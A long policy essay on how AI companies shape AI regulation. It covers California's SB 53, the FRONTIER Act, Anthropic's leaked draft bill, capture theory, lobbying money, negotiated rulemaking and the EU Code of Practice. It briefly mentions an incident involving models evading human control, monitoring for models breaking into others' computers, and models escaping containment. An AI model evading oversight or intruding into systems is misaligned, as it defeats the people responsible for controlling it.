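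The incident also reflects badly on some of the industry's advice. In 2025 the Chamber of Progress objected to SB 53's provisions on models evading human control, calling such risks "highly abstract." Legislators kept the provisions but made them too narrow to cover the incident, which happened ten months after the law passed.

That August, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct such as breaking into someone else's computers, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. OpenAI now had information that legislators had lacked in 2025. Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. But the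 legislature had only days left in its session when OpenAI made the request.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds a less flattering explanation in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said that costly monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if the requirements eventually applied to them. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required a lot of engineering and computing power and had delayed research. Kimura also thought the protections might be needed.

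Anthropic, the company most responsible for the template, also changed its position less than a year after SB 53 passed. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* described transparency as "no longer sufficient." Besides the government power to block models, which Amodei had already called for, Anthropic wanted a computing threshold ten times lower than SB 53's and fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

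This is roughly what Collingridge would have predicted, and it suits a law that legislators can easily revise. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature still has to act on them. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems. The scheme is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, so it only partly replaces the audits that legislators removed from SB 53.

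### The price of refusing an early deal

Some of the companies and investors that opposed regulation spent 2025 and early 2026 trying to block state laws without accepting a federal one. *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, a May 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that this was a mistake. While Congress did nothing, states passed stronger laws, and each one raised the minimum that safety advocates would accept in a federal deal. In 2025, opponents might have been able to get a ban on state rules by accepting a modest federal transparency law. Transformer argued that after Illinois required audits, a federal bill without them looked untenable. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that advocates have "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books."

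Wisor's group backed all three state laws, so it benefits if opponents believe this. But some later events fit the argument. The federal draft that appeared about a week afterward included a form of independent verification. In June, Anthropic said Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's new proposal, which goes well beyond SB 53. Anthropic might have accepted a weaker deal in September 2025.

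The opponents haven't lost much by waiting so far, though. New York's law was weakened before it took effect, and of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. The big laboratories that would have to pay for those audits supported them, which suggests that they don't expect much trouble. Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network fought the Illinois bill, but the law applies only to the largest developers, so nearly all startups are exempt. It also isn't clear that an early compromise would have lasted. Congress can't stop a later Congress from passing stricter rules, and the models released in 2026 would have given it plenty of reasons to do so.

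## What engagement costs: capture, money and lost trust

Anthropic has probably done more than any other frontier developer to shape American AI law, and in October 2026 safety advocates accused it of trying to weaken that law. Step 5 of the engagement argument is that the gains from engaging early outweigh drawbacks like this one. By engaging, the company attracts suspicion and makes promises that others can hold it to. The public is worse off if the company's advice leads to weak rules, or to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

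### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit by giving politicians votes and money. The benefits can include subsidies, fixed prices, or limits on new competitors and substitute products.

Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with more trucks on farms allowed heavier trucks. So did states where railroads mostly carried long-distance freight, which trucks could hardly compete for.

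In Stigler's account of regulatory capture, rules tend to be too strict because established firms want a burden that keeps newcomers out. Later researchers described the opposite problem, in which companies obtain weak rules or none at all.

A rule that firms like may be a good rule, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned against inferring capture from who benefits. His *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a drug regulator that learns about companies as they submit products. The regulator approves drugs from large, established companies faster because it knows more about those companies. An outsider who saw the approval times would suspect favoritism, although no company in the model has any hold over the regulator.

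Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), build partly on Carpenter's work. Their definition of regulatory capture has two parts, and both must hold:

1. A policy outcome goes against the public interest.
2. That outcome results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms.

A rule reflects capture only if companies lobbied for it and the public is worse off as a result. If Anthropic's letter is the reason California gives developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, instead of the 72 hours in the earlier bill, that would be industry influence, but it would be capture only if the public would have been better off with 72 hours.

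Defining capture requires a view of the public interest, and people disagree about what that interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, they heard 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### What the experts worried about

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think tank experts in January and February 2024. They didn't contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

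| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
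| Media capture | Influence the coverage that officials read | 7 |

Only four experts called donations and gifts important. Just one mentioned information overload, in which companies send officials more material than they can assess.

Agenda-setting includes publishing a voluntary standard and letting officials adopt it. The experts gave Anthropic's 2023 safety framework and the companies' commitments to the White House as examples. Anthropic's framework later became the template for state laws, which looked like a success for early engagement. Whether it was also a step toward capture depends on whether the template is good policy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

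A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than anyone else in the room. The staffer compared this to disputing military strategy using the military's own statistics, when "it feels like you're just losing." Officials who ask for firms' knowledge, as step 3 recommends, may find that the whole debate becomes technical. Questions such as how much risk the public should accept can then go undiscussed.

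The counts record what well-placed interviewees worried about, and the list in front of them may have prompted some answers. The counts aren't evidence that any mechanism changed a law. Most interviewees didn't believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

### The advantage of arriving first

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between officials and a growing industry. Officials learn what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it. Meanwhile the industry gains employees, money and public sympathy, all of which help it in politics. By the time officials know which rule they want, companies may be strong enough to block it. Callander worries that politicians will come to depend on a technology's makers, which differs from Collingridge's worry that society would come to depend on the technology itself.

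There is a similar race inside the industry. The first companies in the market are also the first to build political influence. If a newcomer arrives with a different technical approach, the early companies can lobby for standards that favor their own. Newcomers expect this, so they copy the leaders' approach and leave others unexplored. A technology can also get locked in because its makers have more practice with it. That practice has some value, whereas Callander considers political lock-in pure waste.

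Suppose a law required every developer to be able to switch off all copies of a model. A company that runs its models on its own servers could comply easily, but one that publishes its weights couldn't. The rule might be right if open models are dangerous enough, but companies with closed models would have a reason to recommend it even if it were wrong.

Callander offers an argument without data, and AI law so far fits it only loosely. Legislators have written the leading labs' approach to managing safety into statutes, but those statutes don't prescribe how to build a model. The argument also gives officials a stronger reason than companies to start early, because if industry's power grows every year, a legislature that waits for perfect information may lose its chance to act.

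### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Sam Altman spent the spring of 2023 asking governments to regulate AI. That June, Time reported that OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter rules. Lawmakers had been considering an amendment to the EU AI Act that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that a general model such as GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself, although some uses of it might be.

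The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 gave developers of general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties instead of treating the models as high-risk. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so its paper may not have made the difference. OpenAI also had a point, because an amendment covering any AI-written text that could pass for human writing would have covered harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

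The gap between what Altman said in public and what OpenAI asked for in private is more damaging than the request itself. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. An official who knows this has reason to discount the next public endorsement, even if it is sincere.

Two interviewees independently raised the case of Mistral, a French AI company. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticizing the technology industry, co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Industry also had far more access to senior European Commission officials than anyone else did. In 2023, 77% of those officials' registered meetings on AI were with companies or their representatives.

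### Lobbyists and campaign money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry had hired 85% of them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. These sums are modest for Washington, where Meta spent over $24 million in 2024.

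Much more money goes into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors the AI industry, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

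Hall and Deardorff doubted that contributions buy many votes, and they were probably right about ordinary donations. A super PAC can work differently, because other legislators may take heavy spending against one of them as a warning. This kind of pressure isn't visible in the text of bills. When Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed.

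Anthropic can reasonably say that it was responding to its opponents' spending. But voters who dislike AI companies' influence on elections can't avoid it by supporting the side that wants more rules, because Anthropic funds that side.

### Three drafts of a federal law

The federal proposals of 2026 show more directly what companies want. U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced its core provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic wrote the third proposal and gave it privately to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16.

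| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of auditors | CAISI licenses them | The Commerce Department licenses those that assess the largest developers | None: they register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Rulemaking | Broad powers for CAISI and Commerce | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments | Commerce can't set standards for auditors or for safe models |
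| Power to block a model | No emergency power | Commerce can suspend a model itself, for a limited time | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| Preemption of state law | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar laws, plus state orders that suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, any company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only a company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending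 would have to hire a licensed auditor for continuous assessment.

Licensing matters because developers pay their own auditors, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Bullock expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause developers the least trouble, since no state agency has explicit power to make rules for auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors a financial reason to report problems. An auditor would lose its license if it approved models that turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

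The June draft was weaker on this point. Bullock noted that it didn't clearly require developers to fix the problems an auditor found. He still called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Courts would probably have applied its preemption clause to any state law that worked mainly by changing how companies develop models, including a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The clause would also have stopped states from responding to new risks through 2029.

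The discussion draft was open to public criticism, and the July bill that followed seven weeks later was stronger. It narrowed the preemption clause and added the power to block a model. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" on the draft. He didn't mention companies, though they surely commented too.

The July bill dropped the June draft's section on whistleblowers, so not every change made it tougher. Commerce could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers but couldn't lower them. If dangerous models became cheap to train, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself, whereas companies could ask Commerce for relief at any time. The new office might also be weak. One critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and the commerce secretary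 alone would choose the official in charge.

### The leak and the reply

Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

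In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the auditors, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry," pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

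Hashim also objects that the draft would freeze the rules, because it would override state safety laws without giving any federal agency the power to update the standards that replaced them. But he thinks its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. So safety advocates could have used parts of the draft, and it makes sense to get such provisions from a company that knows its own security problems.

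Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics that weekend in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's June proposals written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. The risk thresholds came from California law, and Cimino agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the preemption clause so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for auditors and in regulating whether a lab can shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called the original wording "not precise enough."

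A company that circulates a bill tells legislators what it would settle for, even though, as Mowshowitz accepts, nobody puts everything they want into a draft. If the developer best known for safety opens with an offer weaker than a bill already before Congress, opponents of that bill can quote the offer.

### Who should be able to stop a model

Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, because the June order had taken its best models offline within hours and officials never published a technical case for it. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it shouldn't be so high that the government never can. He compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

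The comparison is partly fair, because American workplace safety officials do have to ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger, though a judge can issue a short restraining order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz replies that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue about it afterward.

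The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. A final order would need a written finding and could last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

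Suppose Commerce learns on a Friday evening that a public model may be helping someone build a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could suspend the model that night. If the warning turned out to be wrong, the developer might lose several weeks of sales. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to convince a judge, so a false alarm would cost the developer much less, but a justified suspension might come too late to help. Since both texts apply only to risks of mass casualties or enormous damage, it seems better for the public that the developer bear the risk of a mistake, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

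A hostile administration could threaten a company with repeated suspensions. The bill tries to limit this danger by making its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around that by giving another reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick's June letter cited.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's draft would have prevented another such letter. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it left export controls and other national security powers in place. If Cimino is right, the draft wouldn't have protected Anthropic from the kind of order it had received.

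### Where the proposals stood at the end of November

Congress had passed none of the three texts by the end of November 2026. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Anthropic's text was only a company proposal. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the science committee also due to consider parts of it. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

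Other House members wanted different approaches. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, had introduced a bill in 2025 to suspend state AI regulation for five years. House Democrats' commission on AI complained that the Obernolte–Trahan draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment." Bullock said this might be true but asked which other bill did meet it.

OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, but not the whole bill. On September 15 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the provision for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal requirement of that kind. The bill would also replace several state laws with one national standard, which OpenAI had sought since at least 2025.

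Endorsing audits is also easier while nobody has settled how to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation. The blueprint's most important requirements, including risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. OpenAI's support still has some value, because a company that has publicly endorsed audits will find it awkward to oppose them once the methods exist.

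### Whether large companies want barriers

There is limited evidence that large AI companies want regulation in order to hurt small ones, as critics often claim and Stigler's theory would predict. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 and later pressed the federal government to block state AI rules, which would be strange if they saw regulation as protection. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that it mattered much.

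One of them reasoned that regulatory barriers made little difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That still seems right for most startups. The other thought developers weren't seeking such barriers because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Congress is now considering a special category for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue.

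Large technology companies have occasionally proposed rules that would suit them. In 2021 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing illegal content. Facebook already had such systems. Critics said smaller platforms would struggle to build them, although Zuckerberg proposed adjusting the requirement to a platform's size.

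Rules can also help large companies that never asked for them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the European Union's main privacy law took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%, and the market for those vendors became about 17% more concentrated as Google gained market share relative to smaller firms. The law harmed competition, but this wasn't capture, because the EU almost certainly didn't write it to help Google.

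Today's proposals for frontier developers mostly avoid that problem by exempting small companies or giving them lighter duties. They may have more effect on competition among large companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their rivals have to match it. According to Bullock, xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal safety framework. A federal minimum standard would therefore cost xAI more than Anthropic, whose framework is more detailed. The public would probably benefit from that standard, even if Anthropic supported it for selfish reasons.

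### What the company pays

For Anthropic, the most obvious cost of engagement has been suspicion. On December 7, 2026, Amodei published a long account of the company's lobbying. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports his disclosures that he had personally written several alternative structures for SB 1047, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, drafted most of the company's letter requesting amendments, and called the governor. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic worked for stronger bills in five other states and played what Amodei considered a key role in the Illinois law.

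Much of this is ordinary lobbying, and some of it probably made the laws stronger. Amodei believed a veto of SB 1047 was almost certain unless a large AI company was at least neutral. But the post drew nearly 1.9 million views and much anger. One critic asked why the head of a private company was designing American law. Others suspected Amodei wanted to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's.

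Amodei's explanation of the leaked draft made things worse. He said he hadn't read it, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. He accepted responsibility for making it look like a complete bill and for preemption language that was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by Amodei's account, his team had gone beyond its intended task. A legislator who receives text from a company now has some reason to ask whether the company's leaders support it.

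Public positions also bind a company. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and critics of the October draft held it to that position. Supporting a law can also expose a company to large fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Lori Trahan's office summarizes it, breaking the transparency or auditing rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

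Engagement has also divided Anthropic from other companies. Anthropic has given money to oppose a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, and Amodei wrote that all the big companies had hated SB 1047. This hurts Anthropic, which can't count on its peers as allies. Callander would see this split as good for the public, because a divided industry is less able to overwhelm politicians, and rival companies may reveal useful information as they lobby against each other.

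Anthropic's engagement has drawn suspicion and so far hasn't given it much influence over federal law. Around the start of December, Amodei again asked Congress to adopt his proposals, which met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Safety advocates think the company asks for too little, and people who want few rules think it asks for too much.

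Companies that lobby through trade associations can avoid some of this, because the association's name goes on the letter. The experts in the 2024 interviews said these associations generally oppose regulation of general-purpose AI, and that their largest members may have the most control over them. If critics mainly punish the companies whose drafts they can read, other developers will have a reason to keep their requests private.

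## Ways to obtain firms' knowledge without letting them write the rules

Officials can learn which AI tests work without relying on a company to draft the bill. They can bargain with companies in public, ask outsiders to write the text, set a rule strict enough that companies volunteer something better, hire their own experts, or license private regulators. All of these options keep companies from controlling the final wording, but that helps less if the writers still have to trust the companies' account of the facts.

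### Negotiated rulemaking

In 1982 Philip Harter, an American administrative lawyer, complained that agencies and firms dealt with each other defensively and at arm's length. Harter proposed that they sit down together before the agency had drafted anything. The Federal Aviation Administration tried this the next year, on how much rest pilots need, and Congress gave the procedure a clear legal basis in 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) describes the steps:

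1. The head of an agency decides that negotiation would serve the public interest. The rule should affect a limited number of identifiable groups, and they should be reasonably likely to agree within a fixed time.
2. The agency publishes a notice that names the proposed members of a committee. People who feel unrepresented have at least 30 days to object or apply for a seat.
3. The committee meets in public, often with a neutral facilitator in the chair. It normally has no more than 25 members, at least one of them from the agency.
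4. The members try to agree on the text of a proposed rule. They must be unanimous unless they have all accepted some other standard.
5. The agency can publish that text as its proposed rule, which then goes through ordinary notice and comment.

Legally, the agency still decides what the rule says. The committee's agreement binds nobody, and a group may even oppose a rule it helped write. But by then the committee has produced a full text, and if the agency ignored it, everyone's work on it would be wasted.

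Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested whether negotiated rulemaking delivered the two main benefits its supporters had promised, faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Federal agencies completed only 35 negotiated rules between 1983 and 1996, less than 0.1% of the total. The EPA issued 12 of them, more than any other agency, so Coglianese compared those with the EPA's other rules.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules |
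|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 2.8 years, or 3.1 with three unfinished rules added | 3.0 years, for the more substantial rules |
| Share that someone challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules, 35% of significant air and waste rules |

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking had expected much better results. An earlier study had found that negotiation saved eleven months, but the study covered only four negotiated rules, which took about half as long as the other eight negotiated rules. Supporters also believed that 80% of the EPA's rules ended up in court, so even a 50% rate would have looked like progress. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, and found that it wasn't based on any analysis.

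In a panel discussion published by FindLaw as *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*, Harter replied that negotiation was a third faster. One negotiated rule, on cleaner gasoline, had taken years to become final, but Harter said the EPA had published the standard six months after the committee finished and then delayed the final rule because oil companies needed time to build refineries. Harter also argued that many lawsuits meant little, because the filing deadline is short and some people sue just to keep their options open.

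The point about lawsuits is fair, but it also applies to ordinary rules. Judges decided two of the six challenges to negotiated rules and 29% of the challenges to EPA rules in general. Harter added that no court had ever reviewed the substance of a rule that matched its committee's agreement. The EPA's rule on asbestos in schools complicates that claim, because an industry group signed the committee's limited agreement but then sued and lost. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better.

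More seriously, the two groups of rules may not have been comparable. Schuck and Kochevar (2014) point out in *Reg Neg Redux* that agencies may have negotiated over rules that would have been slow and contentious anyway. The comparison could also be biased in negotiation's favor, since the law steers agencies toward negotiating on subjects where agreement is likely. Twelve rules from one agency can't settle this, but they make it hard to believe that negotiation saves a lot of time or prevents most lawsuits.

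Neither measure shows how much the officials learned. Another study, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, found that people who negotiated rules were happier with the quality of the information than people who commented on ordinary ones. But the negotiators were rating a process in which they had invested heavily. Schuck and Kochevar note that they used nearly twice as large a share of their resources to take part. That burden would be much harder for an advocacy group with five employees to bear than for Google.

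A committee also learns little about people who aren't on it. Environmental groups negotiating a rule on furniture coatings worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the committee agreed to list some as "of potential concern." Three chemical industry associations, none of which had a seat, sued over the list. The gasoline rule made tank truck companies liable for fuel that didn't meet the standard. Their association, which also had no seat, sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule.

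Even the members can miss things. An EPA official later told Coglianese that during talks about leaks from chemical plants, the official noticed the industry's negotiators overlooking a problem with compressors. The official kept quiet, and the companies found the problem afterward and raised it in court. This reverses the usual worry that companies will withhold what they know from regulators.

Critics have mainly objected that negotiating rules invites regulatory capture. In a 1996 case, an Education Department official had promised student loan companies that the department would follow the negotiators' consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. Judge Richard Posner wrote that this sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated," and the court refused to enforce the promise. The law professor William Funk had earlier found that the parties negotiating a rule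 on wood stoves used scientific data as bargaining chips. The EPA then presented the negotiated rule as its own reasoned decision.

Schuck and Kochevar reply that a negotiated rule still has to survive public comment and the courts, and that a committee at least exposes influence that companies would otherwise use in private. This is a good answer when well-organized groups disagree, but a weaker one when they have all signed the agreement, because few others have the money and knowledge to object.

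The procedure suits frontier AI in that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but its slow pace is a bigger problem. A committee that started in early 2024 and took the EPA's average of 2.8 years would have finished in late 2026 and done most of its bargaining before the public had heard of Mythos.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but leaves many of the details open. Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to the most advanced models.

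Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. One was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. The European Commission's AI Office coordinated the work, which involved over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the OECD. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

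The chairs also held separate workshops for model developers, which makes sense because a developer won't explain its unpublished evaluations to a thousand people, some of whom work for competitors. But two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave big technology companies privileged access, while everyone else had much less opportunity to speak.

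The chief executives of Airbus, BNP Paribas and other companies also complained that the rules were unclear and threatened competitiveness, and urged the EU to pause, Verdict reported. Businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it refused, according to IAPP. Either side might complain about any text to influence the next draft, so complaints from both don't prove that the chairs got the balance right.

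The drafts changed in important ways. The December version treated large-scale illegal discrimination as one of the main risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. In March the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Civil society groups objected strongly. The change suited developers, but the chairs might have made it without any lobbying, because some experts also thought the chapter should concentrate on catastrophic risks.

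Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, as did the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

A company that signs gets simpler treatment. The Commission checks whether it is following the Code, whereas a company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance with the Act another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company loses this benefit for any chapter it opts out of. The long list of signatures therefore shows that companies preferred the Code to the uncertainty of going without it, but not that the Code is demanding. Several signatories had already published safety frameworks covering some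 of the same topics.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* explains. That date applies to new models, and older ones have until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether the AI Office can catch a developer that signs the Code and then ignores it.

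Most signatories of the Code have joined a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it consistently. Officials will probably learn a lot from the taskforce, but it also gives companies a new way to influence how officials read the Code. A company that lost an argument over the wording may be able to reopen it there as a question of interpretation, and the academics and campaigners who commented on the drafts are not members.

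### Strict default rules

Officials can also write a demanding rule themselves and exempt any company that proves an alternative works equally well. This gives companies a reason to disclose what they know. Lawyers sometimes call this an information-forcing rule.

Suppose a law makes developers wait 90 days before releasing a new frontier model, so that outsiders can test it. A developer may release after 20 days if it proves to the regulator that its own testing finds the same problems in that time. Preparing the proof costs $10 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

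| | Large developer, good test | Large developer, poor test | Small developer, good test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each day's delay | $1 million | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Cost of waiting 90 days | $90 million | $90 million | $9 million |
| Cost of the proof and 20 days' wait | $30 million | Can't prove it | $12 million |
| Best choice | Disclose the test | Wait | Wait |

The large developer with a good test saves $60 million by disclosing it. Under a lenient default, companies could release at once unless the regulator showed that they should wait. The same developer would then keep quiet, because anything it disclosed could only delay its release.

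The small developer has a good test but waits, because proving that the test works would cost more than the exemption would save. The regulator could let small companies use a test that a larger company has already proved. But the larger company would then pay for its rivals' exemption, so it might prefer a test that nobody else can run.

A company could also spend its money on lobbying to abolish the rule. Suppose lobbying costs $20 million and, if it succeeds, ends the wait altogether. If the law allowed no exceptions, ending the wait would save the large developer $90 million, so it would lobby whenever it saw more than a 22% chance of success. With the exception, ending the wait would save it only $30 million, so lobbying would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 67%. A strict rule may therefore last longer if it includes an exception that companies can realistically use.

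The Clean Air Act of 1970 worked somewhat like this, because carmakers had to prove their case to get an extra year. Coglianese describes a later case in which an unwelcome proposal had a similar effect. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant in northern Arizona cut its sulfur emissions by 70%, measured over 30-day periods, to clear the haze over the Grand Canyon. The estimated cost was $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut, measured over three hours.

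Neither side liked the EPA's proposal, so both had a reason to look for something better. After two months of talks, they agreed on a 90% cut averaged over a full year. Averaging over a year presumably let the plant offset days of high emissions, which the owners would have understood better than the EPA did. Five irrigation districts that bought power from the plant hadn't taken part in the talks. They sued because they expected higher bills, but lost the case.

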